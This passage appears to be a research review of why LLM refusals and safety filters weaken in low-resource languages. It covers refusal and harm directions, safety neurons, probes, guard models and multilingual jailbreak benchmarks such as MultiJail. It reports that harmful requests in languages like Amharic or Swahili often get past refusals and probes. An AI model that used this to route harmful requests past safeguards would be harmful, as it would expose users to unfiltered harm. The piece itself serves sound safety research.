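These results are hard to reconcile with a universal refusal direction, but they don't rule out a shared one at a different depth. Oppong and colleagues looked at layers 14 to 24, whereas Wang and colleagues found the strongest similarity in Llama around layer 12. Oppong and colleagues also made no interventions, so we can't tell from their results whether later layers would respond to the English direction, as they did in Bashkir even though the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one.

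*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about harmless requests. Its method raises a state's position along the English direction to a chosen minimum. At the strongest setting in Qwen2.5 7B, refusal of harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, rose from 2% to 51%, while the model refused only 6% of harmless ones. In Hausa, refusal of harmful requests rose from 4% to 55%, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones. The English direction seems to have increased refusal mainly for harmful requests in Igala, but in Hausa it mostly made the model refuse more requests of both kinds.

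This evidence deserves little weight. In the smaller models, many of the apparent refusals only expressed uncertainty about the language. The tables also contain errors, including a 21-point gain for Arabic in Llama 3 8B on top of a 90% refusal rate, which would put the total above 100%. The paper still shows the risk of measuring refusal only on harmful requests, because the same method made Llama 3 8B refuse at least 96% of harmless requests in every language tested.

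### Shared neurons and pathways

A direction describes the state that refusal depends on, but not which parts of the network produce or use that state. Two studies from 2026 looked for those parts.

*Who Transfers Safety?*, an ICML 2026 paper, looked for safety neurons in the attention heads. It ranked the neurons in each layer by their effect on the model's output, separately for 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers. A language's safety neurons are those in the top 3% for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. They made up less than 0.3% of all the neurons, because over 90% of the neurons in the top 3% for harmless requests were also in the top 3% for harmful ones. The shared safety neurons for Bengali, for example, are those that are also safety neurons for English.

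Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that individual neurons don't fully explain refusal because it depends on how components in different layers work together. They used a similar contrast to choose neurons in the feed-forward components, then linked pairs in neighbouring layers. One kind of link joins neurons that tend to be active together, more so on harmful requests than on harmless ones. The other joins neurons where changing the first affects the second more than changing a random neuron would. Together, the links form a language's safety pathway, and the shared part is whatever overlaps with the English pathway.

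Experiments that weaken refusal through directions or through these components suggest that refusal depends partly on the same mechanisms in different languages. In both component studies, models were safer in languages that shared more components with English. But the amount of training data in a language could explain both the sharing and the safety.

Even if two languages use the same neurons, those neurons could carry different signals in each. Miao and colleagues checked this by measuring how each neuron's activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. In the shared pathways, the pattern of differences in other languages resembled the English pattern, and did so more closely than in random pathways. This is some evidence that the neurons carry similar signals across languages, but the researchers had selected them for their role in refusal in both languages, so some resemblance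 was likely.

### Whether the chosen components matter for training

Both studies then tried to strengthen refusal. They trained the model on harmful requests and refusals translated into several languages, but changed only the components identified in English, which were less than 1% of the parameters. For comparison, they applied the same training to an equal number of random components. These are the attack success rates on MultiJail, the share of harmful prompts for which a judge model decided that the attack had worked:

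| Model | Components | Before | Random components trained | Chosen components trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pathways | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Pathways | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | Neurons | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | Pathways | 28.1% | 26.9% | 8.3% |

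The chosen components always did better than random ones, which made almost no difference in Qwen. Random components made a larger difference in the other models, although *Who Transfers Safety?* describes the effect of random neurons as marginal. In Gemma, random neurons achieved 62% of the improvement. In Llama, random pathways achieved 85% of it, and 96% on the other benchmark, AdvBench-x. Most of the improvement in Llama therefore came from the training data, and the choice of components added less.

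Miao and colleagues also checked whether their training made the models refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful, refusal fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama and rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. Unlike adding a direction in Llama 3 8B, the training did not cause widespread refusal.

None of this shows that safety training in one language carries over to another, because the training data included the languages in the test. Miao and colleagues give an approximation that makes the problem clear. Let $g_E$ and $g_T$ be the gradients of the training loss on English and Thai refusals, restricted to the parameters being trained. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the Thai data and $\eta$ is the size of the training step, the change in the Thai loss is roughly

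$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta \left( g_T \cdot g_E + \alpha \, \|g_T\|^2 \right)$$

The second term comes from training on Thai, so it lowers the Thai loss even if the two languages share nothing. Only the first term depends on sharing, and it lowers the Thai loss if English and Thai training would change the parameters in similar ways. Leaving Thai out of the training data sets $\alpha$ to zero and removes the second term.

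Both studies ran this test, leaving out one language at a time and measuring the attack success rate in that language. These are the averages over five languages:

| Study | Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Who Transfers Safety?* | Llama 3.1 8B | 31% to 6% | 41% to 10% |
| Miao and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 3.7% to 0.7% | 10.1% to 3.9% |

Strengthening the chosen components improved refusal even in languages that were left out of the training, but by less than when those languages were included. In Llama, attacks in Bengali succeeded 13% and 15% of the time on the two benchmarks when the training left Bengali out, but less than 7% of the time on both when it was included.

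Neither study repeated this test with random components. Random components accounted for much of the improvement in the main comparison, so they might also have helped the left-out languages. The result is therefore good evidence that refusal training generalises across languages, but weak evidence that it does so through these particular neurons or pathways. The left-out languages may also have benefited from a language other than English. When Bengali was left out, for instance, the training still included Nepali, a related language.

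Training on English alone removes that possibility and more directly tests the assumption that English safety training will protect other languages. The results are inconsistent. When *Who Transfers Safety?* trained only the safety neurons in Gemma on English data, the average attack success rate on AdvBench-x rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. When Miao and colleagues trained the safety pathways in the same model on English data, the rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2%. In Qwen, English-only training of the pathways left the rate on MultiJail at 23%, compared with 8% after training in all the languages.

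## Why a shared harm signal can still fail to produce a refusal

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful, pass that signal on to later layers and tokens, and write a refusal instead of an answer. If it refuses a request in English but answers it in Hindi, any of these steps could have failed, and the harmful answer alone isn't enough to tell which.

The tests described so far can help distinguish these explanations. If recognition fails in Hindi, a probe trained on English should struggle to tell harmful Hindi requests from harmless ones that resemble them. If the signal exists but is too weak, the probe should succeed, and adding more of the signal should restore refusals. If later layers don't act on the signal in Hindi, adding more of it should have little effect.

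### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated recognition of harm from refusal in English, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first deleted the tokens that a chat template adds after the request. Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' rates fell from nearly 100% to between 81% and 85%. Much of the decision to refuse seemed to happen only after the request had ended.

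They therefore compared two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template. At each one they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Then they scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered}})$$

The model's mistakes help separate harmfulness from refusal, because in these cases it answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly scored as harmful, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored as harmless. At the last template token the pattern reversed, though in Llama 2 only in the later layers. The model's states therefore group by harmfulness at the last request token and by whether it is about to refuse at the last template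 token.

Zhao and colleagues also took a direction from each position and added it to harmless requests. In Llama 3, both directions caused refusals (94% and 100% at their best layers), so refusal rates couldn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the harmfulness direction only made the model more inclined to refuse, it would also have favoured "No".

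A model can also stop refusing harmful requests while still recognising them as harmful. After training on up to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, a model began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm scores at the last token of those requests hardly changed. These experiments involved only one language, but they show that a drop in refusals is poor evidence that a model has become worse at recognising harm.

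### Harm directions in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan followed the gap between languages through a whole model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the language modelling conference COLM. They studied Sarvam-30B, an open mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indic languages. It has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Every layer except the first contains 128 small networks called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

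The prompts were 100 harmful requests, each with a closely matched benign twin, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The twins make a harm direction less likely to reflect differences in topic rather than harm.

A probe identified the input language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Guessing among six languages would give 17%, so layer 11 still contains some information about language, but much less than layers 1 and 18. At layer 11, the English harm direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Indic ones, which had a similarity of about 0.95 with each other.

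The vectors differed more in length. The English one was 37.4 units long and the Indic ones were 22 to 25. Oppong and colleagues' measure multiplies the cosine by the ratio of lengths, and by that measure the Indic vectors contain only 53% to 60% of the English one. The harm vectors therefore point in nearly the same direction in all six languages, but English requests produce a considerably stronger signal.

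Kompella and Mahajan then computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average state in runs that complied from the average in runs that refused. It was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10, which fits the separation between harm and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found in English. The refusal direction's length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, although states usually get longer in later layers.

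The harm signal was still related to whether the model refused. At layer 9, refused runs scored 0.95 standard deviations higher along the harm direction than answered runs. If both groups are normally distributed, a refused run would score higher than an answered one about 75% of the time. Kompella and Mahajan call this separation weak, but it is large enough to matter if refusal depends on a threshold.

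### Adding the harm signal once or at every step

Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass did not produce a lasting increase in the log probability of refusal tokens. Read through the logit lens, this log probability was higher than without the addition by 1.70 at layer 10, 1.62 at layer 12 and 0.62 at layer 14. At the output, it was 1.31 lower.

Adding the harm direction again for every token the model generated worked much better. With a vector about 27% as long as a typical state, the model refused 65% of the harmful Indic requests that it had previously answered (95% interval 50% to 78%). A random vector of the same length produced refusals in about 13%, so disturbing the model's state explains only a small part of the effect. With the harm direction added, the model refused just 4% of benign requests, which is evidence that it wasn't refusing everything.

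The success rate also depended on the layer, falling from 93% at layer 8 to 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. The outcome of each pass seems to be set around layers 11 and 12, and the refusal seems to build up over many passes as the model reasons. This buildup may be specific to reasoning models, because a model that answers immediately has no reasoning over which a signal could accumulate.

The Indic states contain a readable harm signal, and in that sense Kompella and Mahajan are right to conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. But that signal was weaker to begin with, and adding more of it restored most of the missing refusals, so an obvious possible explanation is that it was too weak to trigger them. Whether to call this a failure of recognition or of passing the signal on depends partly on how those terms are defined.

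### Experts that overlap in the middle and not at the end

A further possibility is that late layers handle the signal differently in each language. To test this, Kompella and Mahajan recorded which experts each prompt used at each layer. For each language, they listed the ten experts whose use correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with whether the prompt was harmful. They compared the lists using the overlap measure $J$ from earlier. For two lists of ten with $k$ experts in common,

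$$J = \frac{k}{20 - k}$$

The average overlap between English and the Indic languages was 0.43 at layer 11, or six shared experts out of ten. At layer 18 it was 0.03, or about half an expert. Two random lists of ten experts from 128 would have an overlap of about 0.04, so by the last layer the overlap had fallen to the level of chance.

This could explain why refusal fails in one language and works in another. But if no expert at layer 18 tracks harm closely, each list of ten is mostly noise, and noisy lists would also overlap at the level of chance. Routing in that layer is not random in general, since the experts that track the type of harm still overlapped at 0.12. The comparison lacks a test of whether the listed experts affect refusal in their own language.

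### Removing a brake on refusal

Kompella and Mahajan also looked for the components that produce the refusal, estimating each one's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the refusal token's score. In layer 18, the experts pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and the attention component pushed against it almost as strongly (−8.9).

Halving the output of that attention component made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had answered, and 1 of 35 benign ones. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by only 9%. The paper reports no random control, so we can't tell whether damping some other component would have had a similar effect. Amplifying the experts was much less useful. Doubling their output more than doubled perplexity and garbled the few answers tested, and tripling the output of one shared expert destroyed the model's fluency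 without producing any refusals.

The upstream addition and the late damping both restored refusals, so it is difficult to tell which step caused the failure. Suppose refusal needs a total score above a threshold, and Hindi requests fall short. Increasing the harm signal or reducing whatever opposes refusal would then help, regardless of which one differs between Hindi and English. To attribute the gap to the late attention component, we would need evidence that it opposes refusal more strongly in Hindi than in English.

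Kompella and Mahajan repeated part of the analysis on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indic languages and 7% in English. Late experts again pushed towards refusal, an attention component opposed them about equally, and the overlap between experts again peaked mid-network and then fell to chance. But amplifying the experts raised the refusal rate by at most 24 percentage points, and the output broke down beyond a certain strength. This version of Qwen doesn't write out its reasoning, so they couldn't use it to test the claim that refusal builds up over generation.

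The detailed account is therefore based on one model. Its refusal counts also rely mainly on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge. The judge agreed with a simple pattern-matching rule in 38 of 39 sampled cases, but people did not check its judgements on a large scale.

### Four African languages

Oppong and colleagues found little of the English refusal vector in most of their tests on Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, whereas the cosines in Sarvam-30B were about 0.90. Because literal and localised prompts still gave very similar vectors, Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the concepts without routing them to the safety mechanisms.

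The choice of harmless prompts weakens this conclusion. The harmful prompts in every language come mainly from the same English benchmark, but the harmless ones come from different collections: a prompt-safety dataset for English, a corpus of parallel English and Twi text for Twi, and general instruction data for the other three. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages therefore includes differences between the collections. The literal and localised vectors also use the same harmless average, which makes them more alike.

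An invented example shows how far this could distort the results. Let $a$, $b$, $h$ and $k$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and suppose

$$r_{\text{English}} = 5a + h, \qquad r_{\text{literal}} = 5b + h, \qquad r_{\text{localised}} = 5b + k$$

Here $5a$ and $5b$ come from the collections, and $h$ and $k$ represent harm. The cosine similarity is 1/26, or 0.04, between English and the literal translation, which represent harm identically, and 25/26, or 0.96, between the literal and localised versions, which represent it in unrelated ways. These measurements would look much like the published ones, but readers would draw the wrong conclusion about which versions share a representation of harm.

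Differences between the prompt collections probably don't explain all of the variation between languages. The harmless Hausa and Swahili prompts came from the same multilingual dataset, but in Llama 3.1 8B the similarity to English was 0.46 for Swahili and −0.03 for Hausa. Native speakers also judged that Llama refused somewhat better in Swahili than in the other African languages.

Failure can begin before any of the three steps, because a model that can't read a request has little chance of recognising harm in it. Qwen2.5 answered a Twi question by saying, in French, that the text seemed to be Wolof, and Mistral's Amharic output contained strings that aren't Amharic words. Oppong and colleagues present one of Mistral's Swahili answers, an offer to find a buyer for stolen goods, as proof that the model understood the request and failed only to route it to refusal. But the note printed with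 that example says the model had limited understanding of the Swahili.

The paper also reports the total probability of standard refusal phrases, which averaged about 1% in the African languages. It's hard to judge how low this is, because there is no corresponding figure for English prompts and the measure doesn't count refusals worded differently. The paper describes its evidence as correlational and recommends activation patching as the next step.

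### Clearly harmless prompts and look-alikes

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) covers two of the same languages, Swahili and Amharic, and two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Across three models, the average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

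Aziz and colleagues averaged a harm direction over the high-resource languages and scored each low-resource prompt by its position along that direction. They measured separation with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even in the weakest results. However, harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource languages. Adding the harm direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed larger amounts of it. This is what we'd expect if the harm signal is recognisable but too weak to reach the threshold for refusal.

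The AUC depends on only one direction, so large differences between prompts in other directions don't lower it, although they would lower a cosine. Aziz and colleagues also used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. These two choices could explain much of the difference from Oppong and colleagues' results. Depth is a less likely explanation for Qwen, because the two studies used adjacent layers, 15 and 16.

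Even so, the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which differ from harmful requests in topic and phrasing. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the separation survives when they don't. They trained a probe on English and measured its AUC in nine other languages, first with unrelated harmless prompts and then with XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

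| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, a probe that looked almost perfect did little better than guessing once the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. Results for a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, were similar. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages.

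Translation errors could also produce this result. A small model translated all the prompts, and the difference between a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike can depend on a single word, such as the word for what someone wants to kill. Balani and Panda checked quality by translating the prompts back into English and measuring their overlap with the originals. Overlap was almost equal for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is evidence against generally poor translation as the cause, but a single mistranslated word could remove the distinction while barely changing the overlap.

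The other problem is the token position. Balani and Panda intended to measure harmfulness rather than refusal, but they read the state at the end of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group by refusal. If the English probe learned to detect upcoming refusals, it would fail in a language where the model answers nearly everything, even if the model had recognised the harm. Repeating the test at the last token of the request would help separate these explanations.

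### Shared features in the middle layers

The studies so far treat harm or refusal as one direction. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look at individual features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in eight languages. At every layer, they chose the five features that best predicted a harmful response and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

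The labels describe the response rather than the request. All the requests were potentially harmful questions, so these features mostly distinguish requests that the model will answer harmfully from those it won't. The study is therefore better evidence about what happens after the model recognises harm than about the recognition itself.

The features predicted the response best in the late layers, with a few exceptions in Llama. But in Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most features in the middle layers. This resembles the pattern in Sarvam-30B, where the harm directions aligned in the middle of the network and the experts diverged by the end. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, languages shared the most features in the late layers, where the overlap between Arabic and Russian harm features reached 0.52.

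English shared the fewest features with other languages in all three models. In Llama's late layers, its overlap with any other language was at most 0.033, or about a third of a feature out of five. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues found near-parallel refusal directions in the same models. But five features are a small part of a model's state, and near-duplicate features in the dictionary can hide sharing.

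Upadhyaya and Sikdar also tested whether the features affect behaviour by removing the five harm features from Hindi runs at one late layer. Harmful responses fell from 27% to 8% in Llama and from 51% to 20% in Qwen. But their judge had instructions to count incoherent answers as safe, and about a fifth to a quarter of the answers were no longer fully fluent. Without a random-feature control, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from damage to the models.

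Another experiment replaced harm features from Vietnamese with ones from Chinese at layer 19. Harmful responses fell slightly in all three models, but Qwen largely stopped writing in Vietnamese. With features less related to language, Qwen kept writing in Vietnamese, but harmful responses fell by 2.4 points instead of 4. In Qwen, the features that seemed most suitable for transfer between the two languages also carried information about which language to write in.

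### How much of the disagreement is about detection

These accounts are compatible for languages in which a model has had substantial training. Sarvam-30B represents harm similarly in English and five Indic languages, and an English probe works well in French and fairly well in Hindi, even with look-alike prompts. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, reports that harmfulness is linearly readable in all but the lowest-resource languages, though the signal is often too weak to trigger refusal. The main open question for these languages is what goes wrong after the model recognises harm.

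The conflict is sharpest for languages such as Amharic and Swahili. Three of the studies examined both in Qwen2.5 7B:

| Study | Measure | Harmless prompts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aziz and colleagues | AUC along a direction from high-resource languages | The same everyday instructions, translated | Far above chance in both |
| Balani and Panda | AUC of a probe trained on English | Look-alikes, translated | 0.56 in Amharic, 0.79 in Swahili |
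| Oppong and colleagues | Share of the English vector present | Different collections for English and other languages | About −1% in both |

Since the model and the languages are the same, the different results must come largely from the prompts and measures. The disagreement still matters for how we interpret the signal. Aziz and colleagues showed that something separates harmful prompts from everyday ones in Amharic, but it could be harmfulness or just the topics typical of harmful prompts. If it's only the topic, the model has not recognised harm in the sense that refusal needs, and amplifying the signal would also make it refuse harmless requests on the same topics.

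A better test would use pairs of harmful and harmless Amharic requests on the same topic, written by native speakers, and read the model's hidden state at the last token of each request. If an English probe separated the pairs, we could copy the harmful and harmless states into runs on harmless English requests, as in the Thai example, to see whether English refusal can use the signal. If it can, the failure occurs at a later step. Otherwise, patching states between Amharic runs would test whether the model represents harm in a separate Amharic form, before we conclude that it fails to recognise harm.

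## What it takes to show that a safety filter works across languages

If patching states from harmful Amharic requests into a model makes it refuse harmless English ones, that would be good evidence that the model represents harm in a shared form. But a company that wants to offer the model in Ethiopia also needs to know how many harmful Amharic requests get through and how many harmless ones get blocked. The patching test measures neither, and its relevance depends on what the company uses as its filter.

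### Refusal, probes and guard models

The simplest safety filter is the model's own refusal. Patching tests this most directly, because researchers change the model's internal states and then count refusals. But a patch that copies states from an English prompt skips the step where the model recognises harm in the other language, so its success rate isn't the refusal rate users will see.

A developer can also train a probe on the model's internal states and block any request that scores above a threshold. Patching gives only indirect evidence that such a probe works across languages. If patched-in Amharic states cause English refusals, they probably resemble harmful English states at that layer and position, so a probe trained on English states from the same place could detect them. But the probe may pick up a part of the state that later layers don't use, or miss a part that they do. It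 may also read from different layers or positions than the patch changes. A patch usually replaces the state at only one token, whereas the best probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) combined the states at every token, and a probe on the last token alone did poorly.

The third option is a guard model, a separate network that reads the request, the answer or both, and labels them safe or unsafe. We can't infer anything about the guard from a patching result on the main model, because the guard has its own internal states. This holds even if both networks started as copies of the same model, since training one as a guard changes how it processes text. We could run separate patching experiments on the guard.

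### A shared direction and a failing filter

An invented probe shows how languages can share a representation of harm while the filter fails in one of them. The probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless requests average 0 in both languages, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives 1% false alarms. If harmful requests average $\mu$, then

$$\text{share caught} = \Phi(\mu - 2.33), \qquad \text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\mu / \sqrt{2}\right)$$

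where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Harmful requests | Average score | AUC | Share caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3.97 | over 0.99 | 95% |
| Other language | 2.5 | 0.96 | 57% |

The filter misses 43% of harmful requests in the other language, even though harm lies along exactly the same direction in both languages and a patching test could correctly find a shared representation. The probe's AUC is also high, at 0.96, meaning that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one 96% of the time. But AUC summarises performance over all thresholds, while a filter uses only one, which developers usually set high to keep false alarms rare.

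Lowering the threshold for the other language would catch more harmful requests, but it may also block many harmless ones. To catch 95% of harmful requests in that language, the threshold would have to fall to 0.86, and the filter would then block 20% of harmless requests. As with adding a refusal direction, this side effect would be smaller if harmless requests in that language also scored lower than in English.

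Work on ordinary text classification supports setting a separate threshold for each language. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends calibrating thresholds per language and never on pooled data, but notes that this requires identifying the language, which is harder for low-resource languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) adds that lowering a language's threshold requires measuring the errors again at the new threshold.

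A weak signal can also undermine a filter that has a second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a probe allows requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the rest to a language model. This saves compute because the language model checks fewer than 10% of requests. Suppose our invented probe allows everything below 1.5, which includes 93% of harmless requests. In English, only 0.7% of harmful requests fall below that score. In the other language 16% do, and improving the second stage would not catch them because they never reach it.

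### Good ranking, poor detection

Real probes show the same gap between ranking and detection. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on development data, but caught only 43% of high-stakes cases in the test sets at a 1% false alarm rate. Our bell curves give 50% for an AUC of 0.95, so they are a reasonable rough guide.

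We can use them to translate the results that Balani and Panda got for Qwen2.5 7B with look-alike harmless prompts. The last column assumes a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on look-alikes in each language:

| Language | AUC | Implied share caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.997 | 94% |
| French | 0.993 | 87% |
| Hindi | 0.931 | 41% |
| Swahili | 0.786 | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.561 | 2% |

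With an AUC of 0.93 in Hindi, a filter set to allow few false alarms would still miss more than half of the harmful prompts. These figures are extrapolations with large uncertainty. Balani and Panda's 95% interval for the Swahili AUC runs from 0.725 to 0.843, which corresponds to catching between 7% and 18% of harmful prompts. Harmless look-alikes are also rarer in real use than in this test, so a developer could tolerate a higher false-alarm rate on them and catch more harmful prompts.

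Evidence about other probes comes mostly from English. *False Sense of Security* (2025), which studies why probes for malicious input fail to generalise, names its mainly English data as a limitation. The datasets that Kramár and colleagues list for testing their Gemini probes vary in length, number of turns and type of attack, but language is not listed as a variation. Strong results on those tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the probes work in Amharic.

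### Separating the causes of failed refusals

There is much more data on the model's own refusal. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations, each a commercial model with particular sampling settings, from five families including GPT, Claude and Gemini. They gave each configuration MultiJail's 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and collected ten answers to each prompt in each language, for a total of 1.9 million. GPT-5.2 judged whether the answers were safe, and agreed with human evaluators on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300.

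A refusal rate mixes the safety of the model with the difficulty of the prompts and of the language. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. The probability that model $j$ answers prompt $i$ safely in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i d}}, \qquad d = \theta_j - \beta_i + \delta_{jL} - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL}$$

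The larger $d$ is, the more likely a safe answer becomes. The terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $\theta_j$ | How safe the model is in English |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer or less safe this model is in language $L$ |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
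| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

In an invented example, a model has $\theta = 2$ and a prompt has $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, so the model answers safely 88% of the time in English. If the rate is 50% in Bengali, the terms for Bengali must add up to a shift of 2, but we can't tell from this one result which term is responsible. If the model does equally badly on most Bengali prompts and other models don't, the problem is $\delta$. If many models fail on this prompt and do well on other Bengali prompts, the problem is $\tau$, and we should check the translation first.

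In 22 of the 61 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English, contrary to the usual assumption that English is safest. Grok models complied with 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain the gap, because only about 2% of Grok's responses showed incomprehension. But all 16 Grok configurations are among the 22, so the count depends heavily on one company's models. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the failure rate was highest in English for 22 of 53 configurations, with more from GPT and fewer from Grok.

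In Javanese and Swahili, 44% and 34% of prompts were unusually hard relative to English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other languages. These prompts more often concerned physical harms such as theft and weapons than abstract ones such as discrimination. A single refusal rate for Swahili would hide this difference, as would a patching test that used only one kind of request.

### Guard models by language

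In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) present a guard model with about half a billion parameters. They say it supports 100 languages after training on 13. The model is based on XLM-R, an older network whose original training text covered all 100. They grouped the languages by the similarity of their XLM-R representations, then chose one or two data-rich languages from each group for safety training.

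Their clearest evidence for transfer comes from smaller experiments. A model trained only on Hindi scored an average F1 of 83.9 in Assamese, against 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than one trained on Sindhi, 86.1 against 85.6. A related language seems to be a good substitute. Across six Indian languages, training on Hindi gave 86.3 and training on Chinese gave 82.7, so transfer between language groups was weaker but still considerable.

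The larger CREST model scored 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in eleven low-resource languages that were absent from its safety training. This is impressive consistency, but F1 combines missed harm and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{false alarms}}$$

A benchmark with only harmful prompts can't produce false alarms, so its score doesn't measure them and overstates the share of harmful prompts a filter catches. MultiJail is meant to contain only harmful prompts. CREST scores 93.3 on it, which corresponds to catching 87% of the prompts. XSTest also includes harmless prompts, and CREST scores 69.8 on it. A filter that blocked everything would score 61.5 on XSTest's usual set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

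*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its two guard models, gives the two kinds of error separately. Its headline figures for the smaller model, 9.5% missed harm and 4.3% false alarms, come from English benchmarks. Its multilingual test gives a very different picture:

| Language group | Smaller model: false alarms | Missed harm | Larger model: false alarms | Missed harm |
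| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

On the multilingual test in *HaloGuard 1.0*, English has a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script languages have rates close to that, the European group has a lower rate, and the Indic and Southeast Asian groups are the outliers. *HaloGuard 1.0* concludes that false alarms rise in every group because it compares them with its headline English rate of 4.3%, which comes from a different test.

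The low rates of missed harm in the Indic languages are misleading, because a filter that blocks two-thirds of harmless requests will also catch most harmful ones. If we again assume that scores follow bell curves, the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts are 3.5 standard deviations apart in English but only 1.1 apart in the Indic group. Raising the Indic threshold until false alarms matched the 22% in English would leave the smaller model missing about 37% of harmful prompts. Changing the threshold cannot widen the gap between harmful and harmless scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* recommends adding harmless Indic training data that lies close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

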